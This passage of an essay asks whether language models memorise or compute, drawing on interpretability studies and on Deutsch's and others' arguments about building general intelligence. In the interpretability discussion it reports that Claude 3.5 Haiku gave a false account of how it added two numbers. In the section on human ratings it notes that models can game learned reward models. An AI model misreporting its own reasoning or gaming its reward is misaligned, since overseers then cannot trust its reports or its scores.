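Some large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces their storage capacity, but not in proportion. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts lost only about a quarter of its storage capacity, although it used 8.8% of its weights at a time.

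The calculation rules out the idea that the model is a recording of its whole training set, but the model could still have memorised a great deal. If a book has 100,000 words of five letters each, 3.6 trillion bits is enough for about seven million books, and someone who knew that many by heart could pass many exams without much thought. A model might also store common phrases and standard methods and recombine them. The calculation assumes that a result for networks of up to 20 million weights still holds for one 50,000 times as large.

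Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text, after removing duplicate passages. They gave each network the first half of a 64-token passage and checked whether it continued with the exact second half. Networks trained on very few passages could complete all of them. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the network had never seen. For networks with such large training sets, reproducing a passage was no evidence of having memorised it. This result doesn't apply to text that appears on thousands of web pages, because the training sets contained no duplicates.

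One suggested explanation is that a network generalises once it runs out of room to memorise each example separately. If that were the whole explanation, small networks should find general rules sooner than large ones.

### Small networks that calculate and large ones that recite

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, used addition and subtraction with the numbers 0 to 9 to test whether networks store answers or compute them. They trained networks of four sizes on 196 of the 200 possible problems and held back 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They trained other networks on 50 statements about capital cities, which a network can only memorise, and then trained others on both tasks together. They tested each held-back arithmetic problem ten times.

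| Weights (arithmetic version) | Held-back problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Held-back problems, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |

The smallest network solved problems it had never seen but couldn't learn the capitals, and the larger ones did the reverse. The largest still failed on the unseen problems after 1.5 million training steps, 50 times the usual number. When the smallest network was trained on both tasks, it did badly at both.

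This is good evidence that the larger networks had memorised their sums, but weaker evidence that the smallest had learned to add. Barron and White reported each network's best test score during training, and the test included the four held-back problems. When they gave the smallest network problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and fewer than 5% of the new subtractions. They call this narrow extrapolation rather than generalisation.

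The explanation that the smallest network had no room to memorise the answers is also doubtful. Each addition has 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18, and each subtraction has 19, from −9 to 9. Specifying one of 19 answers takes about 4.25 bits, so specifying the answers to all 196 problems takes about 830 bits. The smallest network could store about 5,300 bits by Morris and colleagues' figure, or 1,100 by Song and Ye's. Those figures come from other networks, but they suggest that the smallest network could have memorised the answers and learned something else first.

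Song and Ye observed this directly in networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. On a seven-hour clock, 2 × 5 = 10 becomes 3, so 3 divided by 2 is 5. They trained networks on half of the division problems for a clock of a given size and tested them on the other half. A 113-hour clock gives 6,328 training problems. Storing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, which by Song and Ye's measurement requires about 55,000 weights.

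Some networks were large enough to memorise all the training answers, yet they learned to solve the unseen problems as soon as they could solve the training ones. Still larger networks memorised first and generalised only later, a delay known as "grokking". Song and Ye argue that training can move towards either memorising or generalising, and that larger networks memorise faster. From their measurements of the two speeds, they could predict only roughly where the delay would begin.

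A large network can therefore do more than recite stored answers. These networks saw thousands of examples, compared with 196 in Barron and White's experiment, which may have made the rule easier to find. Barron and White mention work by Maltoni and Ferrara, who trained a network of the same basic type on binary arithmetic and found that it generalised to new sums.

### Calculations found inside networks

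A correct answer to a new problem shows that a network did something other than recite, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it did. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published one of the first thorough analyses of this kind, which Song and Ye cite. They studied a small network that had learned addition in clock arithmetic and found that it used trigonometry.

The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock. To add 5 hours to 10 o'clock, treat the numbers as angles of 150° and 300°. The cosine and sine of the combined angle follow from those of the separate angles:

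cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

Here the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The only angle on the clock with that cosine and sine is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. Nobody had programmed this method into the network. The method works for any pair of numbers on the clock, including pairs not in the training examples, so the network was calculating by any reasonable standard. However, the network was tiny and did only one thing.

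*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes another early experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the network's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

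A probe shows only that information about the board is there, not that the network kept track of the board and used it to choose moves. The network might not use the information, or a powerful enough probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information. A stronger test is to change the information and see whether the network's answer changes to match.

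#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for a particular idea, such as Texas. Then they traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

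When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The trace showed that the model had computed this answer at least partly in steps, rather than only retrieving it whole. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time, so the model was partly using a shortcut.

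The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed the last digit, using a feature that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and indicated a result ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had traced.

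The model finds the last digit with a lookup table, which the researchers compare to the table of one-digit sums that many people memorise. This table needs only 100 entries, while a table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model also used the table in text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995, the feature for 6 plus 9 became active and helped the model predict the date. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

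Sorting networks into those that store answers and those that compute them would therefore be misleading. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) supports this with a different method, measuring how sharply a model's error rises when its weights are changed slightly in various directions. It places arithmetic and the recall of facts on a continuum that runs from reciting long passages to fresh reasoning.

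Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model did.

#### Swapping an unspoken thought

Gurnee and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, tested hidden intermediate steps more systematically in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for a pattern of internal activity for each word in a model's vocabulary. The pattern for "spider", for example, is the one that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. By checking which patterns are strong at a given moment, the researchers can list words that the model is ready to say but may never say.

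Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and its internal pattern for "spider" was active while it produced the answer, although the word appears in neither the phrase nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A model processes text through a series of layers, and swapping the intermediate word had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number, rather than that the pattern for "spider" contained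 a trace of "8" and swapping it altered the answer directly.

A string-searching machine with "8" stored against the whole question would have no "spider" to replace, so for the questions where the swap worked, the model was not simply looking up a finished answer. Each of the two steps might still be a lookup, one from web-spinning to spiders and the other from spiders to eight legs, but linked lookups need far fewer entries than a table of complete questions. For 100 animals, ten descriptions of each and 20 facts to ask about, a table of complete questions would need 20,000 entries. Two linked tables would need 1,000 entries to identify the animals and 2,000 for the facts, and a new fact about spiders would immediately be available for all ten descriptions.

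The researchers also tested whether the model uses the same internal pattern to answer different kinds of questions. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the replacement produced the matching answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently.

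Finally, the researchers suppressed the strongest of these patterns wherever they occurred. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. Its recall of trivia also got much worse, so the patterns are not used only for reasoning. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

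Even on the better models, three swaps in ten failed, and the basic technique finds only ideas that correspond to a single token. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) called the finding a landmark but pointed out differences from the brain. In particular, brain activity can sustain itself in loops, whereas the model passes information forward through its layers once for each token. This difference matters for their question about consciousness but less for Block's, because he didn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do.

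Claude uses one pattern for several kinds of question, which is a step towards the "richness" that Block found missing from his machine. Block never said how much richness would be enough.

### The lookup table theory

Researchers chose the questions in these experiments partly because they were easy to trace. Some people draw a different conclusion from where models succeed and fail. In a draft essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) proposes that a language model can do a task if and only if it was trained on "sufficiently similar tasks". On this theory, models have seen far more examples than any person has but are worse at generalising from them, so the rarity of a task should predict a model's success better than a person's.

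Cunningham compares chess with "chmess", a version with slightly altered rules. A typical language model would be far better at chess than at chmess because so much of its skill comes from imitation, while a typical person would be only somewhat better at chess.

Under the theory, a model can do a rare task if it can split the task into common ones. Almost nobody has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is familiar. This could also explain why models fail more often on long tasks. Suppose 95% of the steps in a certain kind of work are familiar. A one-step task then has a 95% chance of being entirely familiar, but a 20-step task has a chance of only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

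*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) supports the theory. It tested five leading models on the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The top models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, two of the most widely used languages, but only 0 to 11% in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck and Whitespace. Worked examples and chances to reflect on mistakes did not close the gap. Any problem that can be solved in Python can in principle be solved in these languages too, so the models did not lack the general idea of how to solve the problems.

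But the obscure languages are also awkward to program in. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and even multiplying two numbers takes a carefully arranged loop, so people who program well in Python would also do worse in it. To test whether rarity hurts models more than people, we would need to compare the models with programmers who had seen equally little Brainfuck. The models tested were also from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

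*Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a language model with 25 million weights that can only solve chess puzzles. On a large set of beginners' puzzles, it beat recent, more general language models that had also been trained on chess. The paper concludes that a model can get a high score by matching patterns, without any deeper understanding of the game. This undermines claims of understanding that rest only on puzzle scores. It doesn't show that every network that plays a board game is matching patterns, and the Othello experiment relied on more than scores.

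In Cunningham's "lookup table" theory, models can handle tasks that only resemble their examples and can break new tasks into parts, which requires some generalisation and some computing. Block's machine, by contrast, needs an entry for the exact conversation so far. The theory is best understood as a claim about how far models generalise, and it may well be right about many tasks.

The theory's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently similar". The 6-plus-9 feature helped Claude 3.5 Haiku with sums, journal dates and tables of astronomical observations. If those tasks count as similar because they all involve the same addition, then recognising the similarity is much of what we would normally call understanding addition. If they don't count as similar, the theory is wrong about this case. A supporter could also stretch the phrase to cover the theorems that AI systems have recently been the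 first to prove, by calling every step of a proof familiar. To be testable, the theory needs a measure of similarity that someone can apply before knowing whether the model succeeds.

### What an accidental copy would do

Suppose a cosmic accident produced an exact copy of Sonnet 4.5, with every weight the same. It would give eight as the number of legs on the web-spinning animal, and six if someone swapped "spider" for "ant". It would write Python as well as the original and have as much trouble with Brainfuck. Every test in which researchers examine or alter the finished network would give the same result for the copy, so researchers can't use these tests to determine whether the copy's lack of a past makes it less intelligent.

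Researchers can also study a network's past by, for example, comparing versions saved at different stages of training. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports one such comparison. In one test, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to know the danger. In the fully trained model, patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" are active while the model is still reading the message. In a version trained only to predict the next word, they become active only when it starts to reply. So the later training seems to have produced the early reaction.

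Dretske's theory relies on this kind of fact because it says a state's content depends on what training strengthened it for. A supporter could use such comparisons to argue that the trained model's warning is about danger and the accidental copy's is not. Someone who thinks only present processing matters could accept every measurement and reply that both models detect the danger equally well.

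## The argument that builders must first know how intelligence works

According to the design-knowledge objection, which is older than electronic computers, builders must know how intelligence works before they can start building general intelligence. They therefore could not produce it through training and work out afterwards how it works, as Neel Nanda and colleagues did with their clock-arithmetic network. Training gave that network a trigonometric method that nobody had designed, and the researchers later worked out what the network was doing.

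### Lovelace's engine and Turing's pupil

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything but "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Lovelace meant that people had to supply the method, but they did not have to know the answers in advance. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. Her main example was a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of mathematics. The same 25 instruction cards would be enough however far along the sequence the engine went.

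In 1950, Turing proposed a machine that would learn a method its makers had not supplied. He estimated that writing a program for his imitation game by hand might take sixty people fifty years, so he suggested a faster way, which was to write a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teach it, partly by rewards and punishments. He wrote that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas ordinary programmers try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

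Turing knew that the idea of a learning machine could sound paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to determine everything it does, including how it learns. He answered that some rules stay fixed while lesser ones change, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a modern neural network, the fixed rules are the program that adjusts the weights, and the changing rules are the weights themselves. Lovelace's remark is true of the program, because engineers wrote every step of it, but it is true of the finished network only if knowing how to order something includes knowing how to start a process that produces it.

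Turing also replied to Lovelace that machines often took him by surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bringsjord and colleagues found this reply very weak, because a machine can surprise people who failed to work out what it would do. One of Turing's own examples supports their criticism. He wrote a tiny program that turned one sixteen-digit number into another and challenged anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones, but nobody would call that program creative. His remark about the ignorant teacher doesn't depend on surprise, and it is the reply that bears on the design-knowledge objection.

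### Deutsch's argument from creativity

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, developed the objection in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. He argues that, by the known laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object in any level of detail. The brain is a physical object, so some program would do what it does. But he thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at writing that program than Turing would have been.

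Deutsch blamed a mistaken theory of knowledge, in which minds get ideas from experience by expecting the future to be like the past. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when it began with 20, because he could explain how the numbers worked. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that people guess at explanations and then look for faults in their guesses. He thinks this ability to create explanations is what distinguishes people from apes and from all existing programs, and that an AGI must have it.

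Programmers usually know what outputs they want. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit has to turn 0 into 32 and 100 into 212, and it doesn't matter how. But suppose you want a program that will produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. You can't give the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, because you would have already created them and the program's answer would not be new. You would have to tell them how to make a program that creates explanations, and nobody knows how to do that.

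Deutsch argued that programmers could not avoid this problem by evolutionary search. In such a search, they would start with many random programs, keep the ones that did best on some test, make varied copies of those and repeat. Deutsch objected that they would have no test to use, because only a judge who can think can tell whether a program thinks, and nobody could automate that judge without already knowing how to write an AGI.

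The whole argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI must be able to create new explanations.
2. Nobody can specify that ability by listing the right outputs.
3. Nobody can find it by automatic search, because the test would require a judge that already had it.
4. So nobody can build an AGI without first having a theory of how minds create explanations.

Deutsch compared trying to build artificial general intelligence without a theory of how intelligence works to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly" if we build them tall enough. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) reproduces the line.

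Deutsch also has a slogan in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) quotes and uses as its title. People confuse the slogan with its converse, as they do with Dretske's title. In Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It*, Brett Hall takes it to mean that we can't program AGI because we don't understand general intelligence. That claim doesn't follow from the slogan, and Deutsch's case for it depends on steps 2 and 3.

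The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to the essay in 2012 with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible but denied that philosophy was the obstacle. He blamed slow hardware, lack of money and the difficulty of getting many different algorithms to work together as one mind. The first two look like good guesses now, since language models depended on far more computing power and money than anyone was devoting to AGI in 2012. The third looks weaker, because a language model is mostly one kind of network trained on a very large scale.

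Other critics attacked Deutsch's view of learning. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of the essay, pointed out that a bare list of years is very little data. A learner that had also seen how other numbers increase could predict that 2000 follows 1999. Deutsch could answer that such a learner has found an explanation of how numbers work. The disagreement would then be partly about what to call the process.

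Deutsch was also optimistic, which his followers sometimes forget. He argued that since people can create explanations and apes can't, this ability must come from the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so we may be only one idea away from AGI. Another commenter objected that if intelligence requires four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, the fourth might be small but would be useless to a programmer who lacked the other three.

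### Hawkins and the principles of the brain

Deutsch called AGI a problem for philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology". Jeff Hawkins, who has studied brains for decades, thinks the missing knowledge is about the brain. The Lifeboat Foundation quotes his claim that brains and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) work on completely different principles. He gives his reasons in *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, published by Fast Company Middle East.

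Hawkins thinks we should judge a learning system by what it learns from and how it represents what it learns, rather than by its outputs. A brain receives signals from the senses and information about how the eyes, hands and body are moving. It predicts what it will sense after each movement, and a wrong prediction reveals a fault in its model of the world. By linking what it senses to where it senses it, the brain builds a model of how things are arranged in space.

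A language model has only text to learn from. Hawkins points out that if somebody writes that all dogs have purple fur, you can look at some dogs, but ChatGPT can't. It also couldn't discover whether there is life on Mars by reading every scientific paper, because someone has to go there and look. He accepts that AlphaFold, a deep learning system that predicts protein shapes, made discoveries, but thinks its answers were in some sense already in the experimental data people had given it.

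Hawkins doesn't really accept premise 1 of the design-knowledge objection. He thinks researchers already understand some of the important principles of intelligence, and his team is building a system that uses them. He complains that most of the industry is using the wrong principles.

Hawkins says the brain is the only thing that everyone agrees is intelligent, and that is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't show that only the brain's principles would work. He also notes that calculators are better than people at arithmetic. The Mars example is about access to evidence, since a brilliant person who never left a library couldn't settle the question either. The claim that AlphaFold's answers were already in the data would also apply to a mathematician, whose theorems are in some sense already in the axioms.

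Deep learning is also compatible with learning through movement, as systems such as Gemini Robotics show. Hawkins could reply that these systems' networks still don't represent space as brains do. That may be true, but he would then have to show that general intelligence requires representing space that way.

### Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, made a more general criticism in his 2008 essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He described an acquaintance who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that our ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work. He thought hoping to build AI without understanding it was like trying to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly. The builder would need the idea of aerodynamic lift, which would show how something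 unlike a bird could fly.

He added that even if someone managed to build AI without understanding it, they would have no reason to expect a good outcome. This is a separate objection, because a person can think that the method will work and that this makes it extremely dangerous.

By 2025, that was Yudkowsky's position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI, but not how the resulting numbers produce its behaviour. Their chapter on how developers make modern AI is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". They expect this process to lead to machines more intelligent than people unless somebody stops it. Yudkowsky still regards missing knowledge as a reason not to build such machines, but he no longer thinks it prevents anyone from building them.

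### Four things a builder might understand

These writers want builders to understand different things. A builder might have a specification of the goal, which states what counts as success. A builder might also know a working principle, such as lift, that explains why a certain kind of device works, or a recipe, which is a process that will produce the device. Finally, a builder might be able to explain in detail how the particular parts of the finished device produce what it does.

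The clock-arithmetic network is a useful example because researchers eventually had all four.

| What a builder might have | In the clock-arithmetic network | Who asks for it | Does training require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification of the goal | The right answer to every problem | Deutsch, for ordinary programs | No, a score that favours better attempts is enough |
| Working principle | Hours on a clock add like angles, so sines and cosines can add them | Deutsch, Hawkins, Yudkowsky in 2008 | No |
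| Recipe | The training program, the network's layout and the examples | Lovelace, Turing | Yes |
| Explanation of the finished product | How the trained weights compute the sines and cosines | Yudkowsky, as a matter of safety | No |

Anyone who chose the cards for Lovelace's engine knew what it would do at each step and usually why, so knowing the recipe was almost the same as having the explanation. Engineers who train a network know a great deal about the recipe, including why small changes to the weights reduce the error, but they can know all this and still be unable to explain how the finished network adds.

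The design-knowledge objection sounds most convincing when "understand" changes meaning between the premises. If understanding means having an explanation, premise 1 is true, because nobody can fully explain how human intelligence works. But premise 2 is then false as a general rule, because the clock-arithmetic network worked before anyone could explain it. If understanding means having a recipe, premise 2 is trivially true, but premise 1 becomes the claim that nobody yet knows how to make an AGI, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

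To avoid this, a defender has to explain why general intelligence, unlike clock arithmetic, can't be produced by people who don't know how it works. Some people have tried to prove that no feasible process could produce it, notably Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, and Iris van Rooij and colleagues. Deutsch argues that without a theory of creativity, nobody could automate the test that a search for an AGI would require.

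### What training uses instead of a thinking judge

Deutsch was right that a search can't succeed without some way to tell better candidates from worse ones. But you can rank candidates without being able to recognise a complete solution. A commenter in the forum discussion gave the example of programs that try to predict whether other programs will ever stop running. Turing proved that no program can get this right in every case, so no judge could fully have the ability being scored. You can still compare two candidates, because if one predicts that a program will never stop and the program stops after an hour, that candidate was wrong.

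#### Predicting text

In the first stage of training a language model, the score depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next in the text. The program that computes the score doesn't have to understand the text, because the people who wrote the text had already done the thinking.

Suppose a physics textbook contains a worked problem, and the next word is the answer. A network will predict that word if it has memorised the page or if it can do the calculation. If the training text contains thousands of similar problems with different numbers, learning to calculate may reduce the error more than memorising each answer would. The training program will strengthen whatever reduces the error, so nobody has to program a definition of calculation into it.

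Deutsch could reply that this rewards only answers people already have, which was his point about the list of explanations of dark matter. But a program can learn from a list of known answers and then answer questions that are not on it, as the clock-arithmetic networks did on a small scale. It is harder to say whether a network can get from known explanations to new ones in the same way. The fact that nobody can list the new explanations in advance doesn't settle this, because it depends on how far training generalises.

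Deutsch's own account of human origins makes his position harder to defend. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argued that evolution favoured creativity in our ancestors because it helped them to copy one another, not because it helped them to innovate, since they hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. To copy a complicated new skill such as making fire, you have to work out what each action is for. If he is right, a process that rewarded faithful copying produced the ability to create explanations without testing for new explanations.

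Training on text also rewards copying complicated human behaviour. Deutsch would say that networks copy as apes do, without grasping the purpose of what they copy, and in 2019 he wrote that no AI could imitate as our ancestors did. But that is a claim about what happens inside networks, which researchers can investigate. It does not support step 3, the claim that nobody could automate a suitable test.

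#### Human ratings

The people who rate a model's answers can think, so Deutsch's condition is met, but they convey information slowly. Choosing the better of two answers conveys at most one bit, so a million choices convey at most a million bits, a tiny fraction of what the training text contains. Turing had noticed the same problem. He wrote that a pupil who learned only from rewards and punishments could receive no more information than their number allowed, and that a child who learned a poem this way would be punished many times. He concluded that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching.

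Developers partly get around the slowness of human rating by training another network to predict the ratings. This network can score far more answers than people could read, and developers can build it without a theory of how people judge answers. But it also learns the raters' mistakes, and a model can learn to get higher scores from it without giving better answers.

Deutsch made a related criticism of using human judges in the Turing test. He wrote that there is no reason to expect a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer to be closer to being a person. Jones and Bergen's experiment supports him, because the instruction that doubled GPT-4.5's success presumably did not make it more intelligent. Ratings are more useful when the judges know the subject and have time to check the answers.

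#### Answers that a program can check

Step 3 is weakest where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. If you divide by each prime number in turn, it takes 24 divisions to find that 89 works. But if someone suggests 89 and 97, a judge who doesn't know the answer or how to find factors can check the suggestion with a single multiplication.

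The proof checkers and code tests that developers use in training have the same advantage on a much larger scale. They can reward a proof or a program that they could not have produced. Step 3 is therefore false for mathematics and programming, where a checker or test doesn't need the ability it tests for.

Explanations are harder to check. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested that a computer could generate hypotheses about dark matter and compare them with existing observations. Another replied that trying every possible hypothesis would be as hopeless as considering every possible sequence of moves in the board game Go, so the computer would need a way to discard bad ideas early. Even then, several hypotheses might fit the observations equally well. Deutsch, following Popper, denies that any test can show an explanation to be true or even probably true.

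Deutsch may be right about that, but human scientists have no such test either, and they manage with arguments, experiments and one another's criticism. Developers can train a model on written records of all three, and can also use experts' ratings and automatic checks. They can therefore look for a model that produces good new explanations without first having the theory Deutsch says they need, though none of this guarantees that a model will learn to do so.

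### A program that chooses its own problems

In 2019, Deutsch added an objection that better scoring would not answer. He wrote that to build an AGI, programmers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. Since 1948, people have improved chess programs by increasingly restricting the programs' search to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win too, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move, or invent a different game. It would create and revise its own objectives, and he thought external rewards would be poison to it. He also doubted that anyone could train a program to be disobedient, since disobeying in order to pass a test of disobedience is a form of obedience.

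Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. A machine that could do any intellectual work on request, but never chose a problem for itself, would come very close to being an AGI if the term is defined by performance, but it would not be one in Deutsch's sense. The two definitions still overlap, because choosing a worthwhile problem is part of a scientist's work.

The rest of the disagreement is about training. A finished system does not necessarily pursue the score used to train it. Deutsch draws a similar distinction in his own account of evolution. He thinks creativity spread among our ancestors because it benefited their genes, but he doesn't think people can pursue only that benefit. He would have to explain why rewards during training must leave a machine unable to choose its own aims, even though natural selection left people able to choose theirs.

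More recently, Deutsch has emphasized how a thinker came to have its aims. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. Deutsch uses the story as evidence of what a system can do, much as Maudlin used a system's origins, and a machine could come to have such a story. His view therefore differs from the causal-history objection, though it sounds similar.

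Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder, Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. Someone would have to check the explanation, because a model's account of how it reached an answer can be false, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. But if the explanation held up, a training process would have produced an AGI by Deutsch's standard. Unless someone had discovered a theory of creativity in the meantime, his claim that the theory must come first would be false.

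## Two attempts to prove that the needed models cannot be obtained

Deutsch thinks people will be able to build an AGI once somebody works out how minds create explanations. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think nobody will ever build one. They argued this in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025), and restated the argument in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a narrower claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but offer a proof that no feasible procedure can learn to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour.

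Either argument would strengthen the design-knowledge objection if it worked. Landgrebe and Smith's would show that we can never get the knowledge we now lack. Van Rooij and colleagues' would rule out training, which is how engineers now build systems they can't explain.

### Complex systems and adequate models

The argument in the book and the 2026 essay runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
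2. General intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely the human organism in its surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever be generally intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which behave in ways that explicit equations can capture. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, the system exchanges energy with its surroundings, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. Conversation is one of their main examples. Each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want, so there is no fixed pattern for a model to capture.

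They describe their position as a strict materialism and don't think minds are made of anything non-physical. They also don't blame slow hardware, because they think a faster computer would only run an inadequate model faster.

This differs from saying that builders must understand what they build. In *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a blogger replied to the book that people often create things without knowing how they work. A commenter answered that this missed the point. As the commenter understood the argument, a network needs training data representative of what it will encounter later, and human intelligence doesn't supply any, however well we understand it. Landgrebe and Smith support this claim with the mathematical concept of ergodicity.

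### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one case for a long time gives the same averages as watching many cases at once. For example, the average will be close to 3.5 whether one person throws a fair die a million times or a million people each throw a fair die once.

Now suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Each person draws one coin and tosses it forever. Half of all tosses come up heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails. This process is non-ergodic, because no person's average matches the average over everybody.

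Landgrebe and Smith give the standard definition of an ergodic system. It starts with the set of all states a system can be in, a probability for each region of that set, and a rule T that moves the system from one state to the next without changing those probabilities. A region is invariant if a system inside it always stays inside and a system outside it never enters. The system is ergodic if every invariant region has probability 0 or 1. The people with two-headed coins occupy an invariant region with probability ½, so the system in the coin example isn't ergodic.

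The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows for an ergodic system. If f is some quantity you can measure, such as the number on a die, and x is the starting state, then as n grows

(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f]

The left side is the average over time in one case, and E[f] is the average over all possible states. The exceptions have probability zero.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. In each round of a game, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so your expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as they lose has their wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%.

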